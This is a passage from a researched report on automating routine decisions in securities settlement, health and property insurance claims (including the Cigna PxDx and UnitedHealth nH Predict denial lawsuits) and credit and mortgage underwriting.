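The rise in affirmation also makes the change look larger than it was. In the months before the switch, firms were already affirming about 90 percent of trades by the old cutoff of 11:30 the next morning, according to DTCC's *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”) Annual Report Amendment*. Much of the later increase therefore came from firms affirming trades in the evening that they would previously have affirmed the next morning. T+1 required this earlier affirmation, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent fails that would have occurred under the old timetable.

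The benefit of lower default risk is easier to see in the clearing fund, where NSCC holds deposits from its members in case one of them cannot pay. DTCC (2024) and two trade associations reported that the fund averaged $9.8 billion after the switch, down 23 percent from $12.8 billion in the preceding three months. They advised against treating same-day settlement as simply the next step, saying it could introduce significant risks and complexities.

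### Missing shares and wrong addresses

Two firms can match a trade and still fail to settle it because the seller does not have the shares. The seller may be waiting for shares it has bought, or may have lent the shares to someone who has not returned them. Affirming the trade earlier does not solve either problem. Missing shares probably explain most NSCC fails, since by that stage the clearing corporation has already fixed what each member owes and to whom.

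The other common cause is a wrong settlement instruction. If a fund changes its custodian on Monday and its broker's file still names the old bank on Tuesday, the broker may send the shares to a bank that is not expecting them, even though the two firms agree on the price and quantity. DTCC told the SEC that an industry survey found problems with these instructions to be among the most common reasons for fails.

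The parties can also name different places of settlement, the depositories where delivery will happen. This matters more in Europe, which has many depositories. The EU, the UK and Switzerland plan to move to T+1 on 11 October 2027. A-Team Insight, which published Sharp's article, reports that almost a year before that, under amended rules from the EU's securities regulator, firms should start completing allocation and confirmation by 11 pm Central European Time on the trade date.

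Europe has no separate affirmation step, so DTCC's *Same‑Day Match Rates* measures readiness by the share of trades that firms match on the trade date. In April 2026 the rate for Europe, the Middle East and Africa was 97.27 percent. But this covers only trades on CTM, whose users have already adopted central matching. Firms that still exchange details by email may be much less ready. Even among CTM's users, only 55 percent gave the place of settlement on every allocation at the end of 2025. DTCC scheduled the field to become mandatory on 3 October 2026.

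### Two records of one trade

Most errors in the terms of a trade are found within a day because the manager and the broker keep independent records of it. They also have opposite interests, since an overcharge to one is income to the other. CTM compares the records on the trade date. If a wrong account number gets past that comparison, the custodian can catch it when the delivery instruction does not match its own records. If nobody catches it, the shares or the cash fail to arrive the next day.

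The same check exposes systemic errors. Suppose the broker's 3-cent commission came from a faulty program that overcharged every client. By that evening its confirmations would not match the records of dozens of managers, and the broker would have a queue of exceptions with the same cause. The student in the earlier grant example lacks this protection because she keeps no separate calculation of her award and the office has no second result to compare with its own.

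However, matching can find only disagreements between the two records. If a trader orders 100,000 shares when the fund wanted 10,000, both records will show 100,000 and the trade can settle without an exception. Shared data can also make the records less independent. If both firms take a fund's account number from ALERT and the entry is wrong, their records will agree, and no one may notice the mistake until the custodian sees the instruction.

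DTCC's own statistics had no second record to check them against. Its first report under Rule 17Ad-27, published in February 2025, overstated some affirmation rates for April, May and June 2024, by roughly 1.5 to 3.5 percent in May and June. Clients could check their own trades, but they could not recalculate the published figures, which the rule requires to be anonymous and aggregated. DTCC found the error through an internal review in June 2025 and resolved it that August.

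## Insurance claims paid or refused by rule

A health insurer receives only one record of a treatment, the claim from the clinic that wants the money, so its computer can't compare two records as computers do for share trades. Instead, it checks the claim against files the insurer already holds, such as its list of members, earlier claims and its contract with the clinic. Most of these checks are written rules, and a claim that passes them all can be paid without anyone reading it.

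### One claim, from the clinic to the payment

Suppose a patient with a painful knee sees a specialist and has an MRI scan at the same clinic. The clinic charges $250 for the visit and $1,200 for the scan. Its billing software sends the insurer an electronic claim in a standard format called the 837, with a code for the diagnosis and one for each service.

The insurer's system first checks that a claim file is readable and complete, then returns a message accepting or rejecting it. CAQH (2024), an organisation that promotes electronic transactions in health care, lists standard messages for this step and later ones. A rejected claim goes back to the clinic to be corrected by hand. Paper claims need more work because someone has to scan them and check that the software read them correctly. Chin (2006) describes a survey of 26 health plans, which held about 14 percent of claims or returned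 them to clinicians because the information was incorrect or incomplete.

The system next checks the patient's membership, confirming that her cover was active on the day of the scan. The claim stops if her name or date of birth doesn't exactly match the file. It may also stop if she has a second insurer that should pay first, because the system then needs to know what that insurer paid. Insurers may differ on whether they trust the claim itself for that information. NADP's *Claims Metrics 2025* (2025), a questionnaire for dental plans, includes a question on this.

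The system then searches for duplicates. It can automatically reject an exact copy of an earlier claim, but a partial match is harder to judge. Two knee scans on one day could be a billing mistake, or the patient could have had both knees scanned. If the codes don't show which, a person has to review the claim.

Coding edits are rules about which services a clinic may bill together, how many times, and for which patients. Suppose a clinic bills one scan without contrast dye and another with it, when a single code covers both at a lower price. The insurer can set the edit to refuse one of the two lines or to hold the claim until a reviewer has read the clinic's notes. Some insurers kept their edits secret, which made it harder for doctors' staff to work out why a payment differed from the bill. The American Medical Association campaigned against this secrecy, and AMA (2012) reports that insurers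 made their edits 33 percent more transparent between 2008 and 2012.

If the plan requires advance approval for a scan, the system searches for an approval that matches the patient, the service and the date. An approval for a scan without dye will not match a claim for a scan with dye. In a 2024 survey by their trade association, insurers reported that 93 percent of commercial medical claims needed no advance approval (AHIP, 2025). The codes may not show whether the patient needed the scan, which is a medical question.

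Pricing replaces the clinic's charges with the contract prices, say $140 for the visit and $600 for the scan, for a total of $740. The claim stops if the system has no price on file, perhaps because the service is new or the insurer and the clinic are still negotiating.

The last calculation is the patient's share. Suppose she has $300 of her deductible left and pays 20 percent of anything above it:

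patient pays 300 + 0.20 × (740 − 300) = $388

insurer pays 740 − 388 = $352

An insurer can require a person to check payments above a set limit, but a $352 payment is unlikely to reach it. The system sends the clinic the money and an electronic remittance advice, and the patient gets an explanation of benefits. If the insurer refuses the claim, federal rules for employers' health plans require a notice that gives the specific reasons, the plan provisions behind them and any missing information (ERISA Advisory Council, *Group Health Plan Claims and Appeals*, 2024).

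Beck (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, told the council on behalf of the insurers that many denials result from missing information and that a later review with more details could reach a different result. But someone on the patient's side has to ask for that review.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* that patients with individual plans sold under the Affordable Care Act appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims. Insurers upheld 56 percent of the appealed denials, which implies that they reversed about 44 percent. An insurer that relied on appeals to expose a faulty rule would therefore learn of very few of the cases it affected. The reasons for denial also suggest that many refusals need no medical judgement. Insurers attributed 14 percent of denials to an excluded service and 9 percent to a missing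 authorisation or referral, but only 6 percent to a lack of medical necessity.

### Why pharmacy claims came first

Pharmacy claims became fully automatic before doctors' and hospitals' claims, largely because they are simpler and more urgent. One code identifies the drug, its strength and its package. Once the pharmacist adds the quantity and the number of days the supply should last, the insurer's computer has most of what it needs to set a price. A hospital claim may contain dozens of services, and the payment can depend on the diagnosis and on how the services combine.

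A pharmacist needs an answer before handing over the medicine, while the patient is standing at the counter. A doctor normally sends the claim after the treatment, so a two-week wait is a nuisance for the clinic but doesn't delay care. An instant refusal can even be useful in a pharmacy, because a patient who comes for a refill a week too early can come back later, and nobody has lost any money. When an insurer refuses a claim for a knee scan, the clinic has already spent money on the scan.

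Advance approval explains much less of the difference. In the survey by AHIP, the insurers' association, 96 percent of commercial drug claims did not need advance approval, only three percentage points more than for medical claims.

### How many claims nobody touches

Software vendors often say that insurers adjudicate about 80 percent of health claims automatically. Evidence from other sources supports this figure, but it is old. In AHIP surveys reported by Managed Healthcare Executive, the rate rose from 37 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2011. AHIP represents insurers, so it isn't a neutral source, but the survey behind the later figures drew on more than 453 million claims.

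The best figures for public programmes come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's 2016 report *Timeliness of Payments for VA Care in the Community* compared Medicare with TRICARE, the health programme for military families, and with the treatment the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) buys from outside doctors.

| Payer | Period | Automatic share | Basis |
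|---|---|---|---|
| Private health insurers | 2002 | 37% of claims | AHIP survey |
| Private health insurers | 2009 | 75% of claims | AHIP survey |
| Private health insurers | 2011 | 79% of claims | AHIP survey |
| Medicare | 2016 report | About 95% of claims | Officials' estimate |
| TRICARE | 2016 report | About 75% of the adjudication process | Contractor's estimate |
| VA outside care | 2016 report | None | GAO's review of the process |

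The rows are not strictly comparable. The Medicare figure is for claims that needed no manual intervention, whereas TRICARE's contractor estimated how much of the process it had automated, so a person may still have handled part of many claims. None of the figures is recent enough to show what insurers do today.

A more common statistic is the share of claims that arrive electronically. CAQH (2020) tracks the adoption of electronic transactions and estimated that completing the move to them would save $13.3 billion of the $40.6 billion the industry spent each year on such paperwork. But a person may still need to decide an electronic claim. In AHIP's surveys, the electronic share rose from 82 to 94 percent between 2009 and 2011, while the share decided automatically rose by only four points. Perhaps the newly electronic claims were the difficult ones, or insurers were already scanning many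 paper claims and deciding those automatically. Either way, paper was no longer the main obstacle to automatic decisions by 2011. In its questionnaire, NADP asks for separate automatic rates for electronic, scanned and hand-keyed claims.

The VA comparison suggests that manual review can slow claims processing. VA staff applied the administrative and clinical criteria to every claim by hand, checked off each approved item and entered reasons for refusing the others. More than 2,000 people worked at 95 locations, and in fiscal year 2014 the agency processed about 13.3 million claims, compared with more than 1.2 billion at Medicare. The following year, the VA processed about 66 percent of claims within 30 days, compared with about 99 percent at Medicare and TRICARE. GAO suspected that even the VA's figure was too high, because the agency counted from the day staff scanned a paper claim, which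 in a small sample seemed to be about two weeks after the claim arrived.

Better software alone would not have closed this gap. The VA ran several programmes with different eligibility and payment rules, and it required medical records for most kinds of claim. For emergency care, a clinician had to judge whether a sensible person without medical training would have thought the situation was an emergency. Medicare had more uniform rules and asked for records on only a small percentage of claims. Much of Medicare's high rate is therefore due to requiring less information before it pays.

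Insurers have a financial reason to automate as much as they can. AHIP put the cost of an automatically adjudicated claim at 99 cents and that of a delayed claim, which often needs manual work, at $3.99. At those costs, an insurer with ten million claims a year would save about $300,000 for each percentage point of claims it moved from delayed to automatic adjudication. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the claims that are still delayed tend to be hard to write rules for.

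### Whether the payment was right

In 2008 the American Medical Association (AMA) began publishing an annual report card on large health insurers. From 2010 the report card included accuracy, meaning whether the insurer paid the amount expected under the doctor's contract or fee schedule. The 2012 edition was based on about 1.1 million electronic claims from more than 380 practices. Private insurers paid the wrong amount on 19.3 percent of claims in 2011, 9.5 percent in 2012 and 7.1 percent in 2013, according to Policy & Medicine's *AMA's National Health Insurer Report Card*.

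Accuracy varied widely between insurers. In 2012, UnitedHealthcare scored 98.3 percent, while Anthem Blue Cross Blue Shield scored 88.6 percent, up from 61.0 percent in 2011. The number of wrong amounts at Anthem in 2011 suggests systemic errors, such as faulty price files. The AMA's own price data may also have been out of date for some contracts, so part of the improvement could have come from both sides correcting their records. The AMA represents doctors, who have an interest in showing that insurers underpay, but its newspaper, American Medical News (2010), blamed the errors mostly on the complexity of the system and differences between insurers' rules.

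A clinic can find this kind of mistake itself, because it has a copy of the contract. If the insurer pays $500 for the knee scan instead of the agreed $600, the clinic's billing staff can compare the payment with the contract, much as two firms compare their records of a trade. But they can do this only after the insurer has paid, and the clinic has to spend money on the checking.

In 2013 Medicare had the best accuracy score on the report cards, 98.1 percent, but it denied 4.92 percent of claims, nine times Cigna's rate of 0.54 percent, according to Health Data Management's *AMA Annual Payer Report Demonstrates Cost Shift to Patients*. The accuracy score covers the amounts that insurers paid, so it doesn't measure whether the denials were right.

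Medicare estimates its improper payments from a sample of claims. Reviewers ask the providers for the medical records and judge whether each payment met the programme's requirements. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *CMS publishes FY 2025 improper payment figures* (2026) reports that the estimated improper payment rate for traditional Medicare, which pays providers for each service, was 6.55 percent in fiscal year 2025, or $28.83 billion, down from 7.66 percent a year earlier. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives a total of $56.7 billion when private Medicare Advantage plans and drug coverage are included.

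Improper payments are often payments with missing paperwork. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, defines them as overpayments, underpayments and payments that the agency lacked enough information to judge. The agency stresses that the improper payment rate does not measure fraud. Suppose a Medicare patient needs a knee scan and the clinic performs it, but the doctor's order is missing from the file. The claim has the right codes and the system pays the right price, but a reviewer who later finds no order counts the whole payment as improper.

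In one study, Medicare paid the expected amount 98 percent of the time, yet it still makes billions of dollars of improper payments. The claims computer processes the codes, and for most claims nobody checks the medical record unless the claim is sampled. The improper payment rate also varies widely by service. For skilled nursing facilities, it was 11.8 percent in 2025, down from 17.2 percent the year before, according to *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025* (Ciolek, 2026).

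### Small property claims

When a customer reports a stolen bicycle, the insurer has to decide whether the theft happened, whether the policy covers it and what the bicycle was worth. Unlike a health insurer, it has no diagnosis code or contract price to work from. Adjusters used to decide by talking to the customer and looking at the evidence.

An insurer can pay small claims with less certainty that they are valid. Suppose an adjuster costs $50 per claim and the average claim is $250. Reviewing every claim saves money only if the adjuster would stop more than one in five of them. If fewer are bad, the insurer loses less by paying them all. This reasoning supports automatic refusals much less, because the customer bears the loss from a wrong one.

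Lemonade, an American company that sells home, pet and car insurance among other products, takes claims through a chatbot called AI Jim. The company states in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US regulators, that the bot handled intake, the first report of a loss, without human intervention 96 percent of the time. But only about 55 percent of claims were automated from start to finish, which is the touchless rate.

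Lemonade's bot can settle claims within the authority the company has given it, in as little as two seconds. It passes a claim to a human expert if the claim exceeds that authority or if the bot detects a concern. Lemonade thus describes payment as the automatic decision. The company also warns investors that its algorithms could overpay claims, the risk one would expect when payment is automatic.

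Allianz, the German insurer, has gone further in automating the work on one kind of claim while keeping a person in the decision. In July 2025 it launched Project Nemo in Australia for food that spoils when a storm cuts off the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows a customer who claims 250 Australian dollars. Seven AI agents, each a program with its own task, handle the claim:

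- A planner starts the work and passes it on.
- A cyber agent oversees data security.
- A coverage agent checks the policy.
- A weather agent looks for a storm that fits the claim.
- A fraud agent looks for signs of fraud.
- A payout agent works out the amount.
- An audit agent reviews the steps and writes a summary.

A claims professional then reads the summary and decides whether to pay. According to Allianz, "payout decisions are never automated" in the project. If so, its touchless rate is zero, despite the seven agents. Allianz says a claim reaches human review less than five minutes after filing. The whole process still takes hours or up to a day, down from several days, so most of the remaining time seems to pass after the agents have finished.

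Allianz's later account, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, last updated in March 2026, describes the human role in Nemo a little differently, with potential rejections going to experienced claims handlers. It may simply omit the person who approves payments, or people could be concentrating on refusals, as at Lemonade. The two accounts don't settle which is the case.

According to Allianz, its Insurance Copilot tool makes recommendations on motor and property claims, and a handler checks the information and decides on coverage and payment. In German pet insurance, the company fully automated 49.7 percent of claims in 2025. Software reads the uploaded invoice and compares it with the policy, and uncertain cases go to a person.

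All three fall under what Allianz calls "human-in-the-loop" oversight, because its principle requires only that designated people monitor the AI and can intervene or correct the results. A person approves the payment on a food-spoilage claim, at least in the first account, but no one looks at almost half of German pet claims before they are paid.

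## Medical-necessity denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth

Many state laws and insurance contracts require a clinician to make any decision to deny a claim as medically unnecessary. Patients are suing two large American insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, because they believe software made these decisions instead.

### Cigna's list of procedures and diagnoses

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, found that the medical director who signed the denial letter had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

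Her refusals came through a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it will pay for each one. When a claim arrives, a computer compares the two codes. If the pair is on the list, Cigna can pay automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes into a batch of refusals for a medical director to sign electronically. Former Cigna doctors said they signed without opening the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to do 50.

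According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The counts come from a company spreadsheet, and former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the counts represent refusals. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. ProPublica could not establish how many claims were approved through PxDx in that period, so the share refused is unknown.

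PxDx made small claims cheaper to refuse. Having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay for a test than to dispute it. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said it solved this problem, and that his group had earlier built something similar at UnitedHealthcare. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. At the time it paid every claim for the test without review. Cigna added the test after its staff estimated that doing so would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

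Cigna told ProPublica that it created the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings", and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. The claim about faster payment may be true of tests that Cigna used to review by hand, but it does not fit the nerve test, because PxDx could hardly speed up payments that Cigna was already making without review. Muney's defence was that the list targeted care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and that individual review would mean hiring many more doctors.

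Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients reach outside review, and Cigna expected only 5 percent to appeal a PxDx refusal at all.

A doctor signs each refusal, so none of them counts as touchless. The doctors' role resembles that of the Dutch grant officers who pressed a button to accept whatever the computer proposed. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires an objective and flexible evaluation of each case.

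### How nH Predict enters a decision

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. After a hospital stay, an older patient may move to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation. The plan covers the stay only while the patient needs skilled care every day and can't in practice get it elsewhere. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, reviews these stays. UnitedHealth renamed the subsidiary Home & Community Care in 2024, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

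naviHealth's model, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. It estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function he or she will regain, how much therapy and help at home will be needed, and how likely a return to hospital is. It also shows where similar patients went when they left.

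UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how it uses the estimates. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, use them to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review whether the patient still qualifies. A coordinator may approve more days but may not refuse them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

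The plaintiffs allege that the model effectively made the denials. Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. The plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth admits that he had the fractures and that the plan did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies that an algorithm made the decision.

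The complaint relies partly on reporting by the health news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, internal documents showed that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the model projected. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint also accuses the company of disciplining and firing employees who departed from the projections. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. Such a target would leave staff almost no room for judgement if it applied to each patient, but more if it applied to the average over many patients, since long stays could offset short ones.

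The model could also influence coverage without a medical director seeing its output. Suppose it projects 17 days for a patient whose therapist expects 25. If the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, a doctor may end coverage eight days earlier than if the review had followed the therapist's estimate. UnitedHealth says coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set these dates, so how often the dates differ from the projections would be better evidence of the model's influence than a doctor's signature on the denial.

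### Why 90 percent is not the error rate

Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that more than 90 percent of appealed claim denials and over 80 percent of appealed preauthorization denials are overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 claim denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800, and the patients who appeal may well have stronger cases than the rest. Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent, so these figures don't establish the "90% error rate" that posts on social media attribute to the model.

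The 0.2 percent appeal rate may be wrong for these patients too. Rogin, reporting for PBS, gives the same rate for federal data on 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021. But HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of refused requests for advance approval in 2023 and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed at least 9.6 percent of all these refusals. Some reversals follow from documents that arrived late, but this minimum is still troubling, and it is more informative than the 90 percent figure.

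Federal investigators found that insurers eventually approved about 95 percent of the skilled-nursing denials that patients appealed, and 97 percent of those naviHealth had processed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The two rates are close, and neither isolates denials that involved nH Predict. The plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of approving any appeal that reaches a late stage, to keep patients from exhausting the appeals process and becoming able to sue. If that is true, some of the reversals are a legal tactic and are weak evidence that the original denials were wrong.

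### Where the lawsuits stand

No court has found that either company let software decide. In both cases, the parties are still gathering evidence and the courts are still deciding who may sue together.

In the UnitedHealth case, Judge John Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that federal Medicare law overrode five of the seven claims. The two remaining claims depend on the company's promise, in the documents it gives members, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. The case is therefore about whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, and the court will not decide whether each patient needed more care.

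In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace physicians. The company did not have to produce the source code, and the magistrate deferred the question of whether the model makes coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that the insurer's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase may reflect the model, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and review procedures, which could also have raised the rate.

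In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group calls the central allegation false and says nobody had taken depositions on the facts by August. The court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). These dates may slip, because in September the magistrate extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

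The Cigna case shows how hard it is for a patient to know which process refused a claim. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the suit continue but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, lacked standing to claim that the PxDx process had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

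Two other patients are now pursuing the case. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Cigna's response is due in January 2027 under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

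### What the reviewer has to do

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

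Texas followed in 2025 with a law that bars automated systems from making adverse determinations, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent medical judgement and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Batch signing, as Cigna's former doctors described it, would break the California rule, because a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds can't have considered 50 medical histories. But none of these laws sets a minimum time per case, and a regulator would need something like Cigna's monthly counts to catch a doctor who only glances at the file. Such a ban is harder to apply to nH Predict, as UnitedHealth describes it, because a clinician chooses the review date and a physician makes the refusal.

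State laws also leave large gaps. They generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. SB 1120 would probably not have helped a patient in Lokken's position, even in California.

### Approving by machine, refusing by hand

In June 2025, insurers' associations announced a pledge by several dozen companies, including Cigna and UnitedHealthcare. The companies aim to issue at least 80 percent of electronic approvals for treatment in real time from 2027, provided the request includes all the necessary clinical documents. Medical professionals will continue to review any request that an insurer declines to approve for clinical reasons. The target covers only approvals, so an insurer could meet it while refusing more requests than before.

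The pledge has different rules for approvals and refusals, with good reason. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, but its analysts can look for patterns in the payment records, whereas the patient bears the consequences of a wrong refusal, which usually comes to light only on appeal. An insurer can also approve a vitamin D test automatically knowing only that most such tests are worth paying for, but to refuse one it has to know that this patient didn't need it.

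Wrong approvals can injure patients through unnecessary treatment, which everyone's premiums pay for. The argument is also weak for refusals that need no medical judgement, such as rejecting a duplicate bill. Medicare and Medicaid have a system that automatically stops wrongly coded claims, but ProPublica reports that it doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds.

By Cigna's account, PxDx already used the recommended division of labour, with software approving claims and doctors signing refusals. Yet the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each case. Requiring a doctor to sign refusals protects patients only if that doctor reads the file and is free to disagree with the software.

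If doctors had spent ten minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials, the reviews would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 145 doctors working full time for two months. Given that expense, Cigna would probably have gone back to paying many of the bills for tests costing a few hundred dollars without review.

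## Credit approval without a loan officer

A health insurer usually decides a claim after the treatment, but a lender has to predict whether someone will repay over the coming years. Loan officers used to judge this from the application. To automate the job, lenders use a formula to estimate the chance of repayment from what earlier borrowers did, and a written rule to turn that estimate into a decision.

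### From points to a decision

From the late 1950s Fair, Isaac, the company now called FICO, built scorecards from samples of old applications that it collected from lenders' credit offices. A scorecard gives points for each attribute of an applicant, and the total represents the odds that he or she will repay. An invented scorecard for a credit card might look like this:

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
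| Late payments in the past two years | None 90, one 50, two or more 10 |
| Share of existing card limits in use | Under 30% 60, 30–70% 40, over 70% 15 |
| Years since first account | Over seven 50, two to seven 35, under two 20 |

In this example a total of 180 means odds of 20 to 1, or 20 customers who repay for each one who defaults. Every 20 extra points double the odds:

odds of repayment = 20 × 2^((score − 180) ÷ 20)

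The 40 points between no late payment and one late payment therefore mean that, other things being equal, a clean record quadruples the odds.

Suppose an applicant has no late payments, uses half of her card limits and opened her first account five years ago. She scores 90 + 40 + 35 = 165, which means odds of about 12 to 1 that she will repay, or an 8 percent chance of default.

The lender now needs a cutoff. If a customer who repays earns it $100 and one who defaults costs it $2,000, it breaks even at odds of 20 to 1, so it approves anyone with at least 180 points. Some people just below that line may have savings or a high income that the scorecard doesn't count, so the lender refers scores from 160 to 179 to an officer and automatically declines anything lower. The applicant with 165 points is therefore an exception, and her application goes to an officer. If she had been using less than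 30 percent of her limits, she would have scored 185 and been approved automatically.

The lender can move these cutoffs without changing the scorecard. If it stops referring applicants for human review and declines everyone who scores below 180, its touchless rate rises to 100 percent, but its predictions don't improve.

A scorecard based on one lender's files works best for people who resemble that lender's existing customers. Credit bureaus hold payment records from many lenders, so a score that uses their data can rank almost anyone who has borrowed before. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) calls this kind of score a generic credit history score. A card issuer could buy such a score and would only have to choose the cutoff for approval.

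Lenders learn about wrong approvals when customers default, but wrong refusals are harder to find because an applicant who never gets the loan cannot show that she would have repaid it. If a programmer enters 0 points instead of 60 for low card use, the lender turns away good customers, and its default rate may even improve. A fault in Wells Fargo's tool for mortgage modifications, which the next section describes, also caused wrong refusals.

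### Mortgage underwriting by software

A mortgage underwriter judges whether a loan is too risky to make. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen argue that individual underwriters are unlikely to see enough defaults to weigh one risk against another. An underwriter who approves 500 loans a year, of which 1 percent fail, would have five failures to learn from, and some might come years later. Five cases are too few to show whether a larger down payment makes up for a missed card payment.

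Other people in the industry pooled large numbers of loan records and used statistics to estimate the chance of default. They found that credit scores, which FICO and others were then developing for consumer debt, greatly improved the estimates.

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae buy mortgages from the lenders that make them, as Duke University (2021) explains. They could spread these methods quickly because a lender has to meet their standards to sell them a loan. According to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, Freddie Mac asked lenders in July 1995 to add bureau scores to their usual review of credit histories and to examine applicants with poor scores most rigorously, so at that stage the scores only guided human review.

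The same year, Freddie introduced Loan Prospector, which scored the credit history together with other features of the borrower and the loan. According to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*, a lender entered the financial details, and the system made a prediction from the performance of similar loans. It classed most applications as acceptable, and the lender could sell those loans to Freddie at once. It sent the rest back for closer review, with suggestions for improving them. Like the health insurers' recent pledge, this arrangement automated approvals and left doubtful cases to people. More than 1,000 lenders were soon using Fannie Mae's equivalent, Desktop Underwriter, for an average of 10,000 transactions a month.

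The software decides whether the predicted risk is acceptable and whether the loan is of a kind that Fannie or Freddie will buy. It relies on information from the lender, who must still verify the borrower's income and job, the source of the down payment, and the value and ownership of the home. If a lender enters a monthly income of $9,000 for someone who earns $6,000, the software will assess the risk using the wrong income. Fannie or Freddie can make a lender buy back a loan with such a mistake, so lenders have a strong reason to check. A mortgage can therefore get an automatic credit decision in minutes and still need weeks of manual work before the borrower receives the money.

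### Larger loans and shared rules

The new models also changed who could borrow and how much. A traditional underwriter might refuse an applicant whose debt payments would be too high relative to income. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen report in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that this ratio adds little to a model's ability to predict default, so the automated systems allowed higher ratios.

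Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024), in *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, estimated the effect by studying places where lenders adopted Loan Prospector early. Adoption increased lending at high loan-to-income ratios by around 18 percent, and these places had an early housing boom. They also calculated that the new standards could explain more than half of the growth in American house prices between 1993 and 2002. This estimate is less certain, because it assumes that later adopters and their customers responded much as the early ones had.

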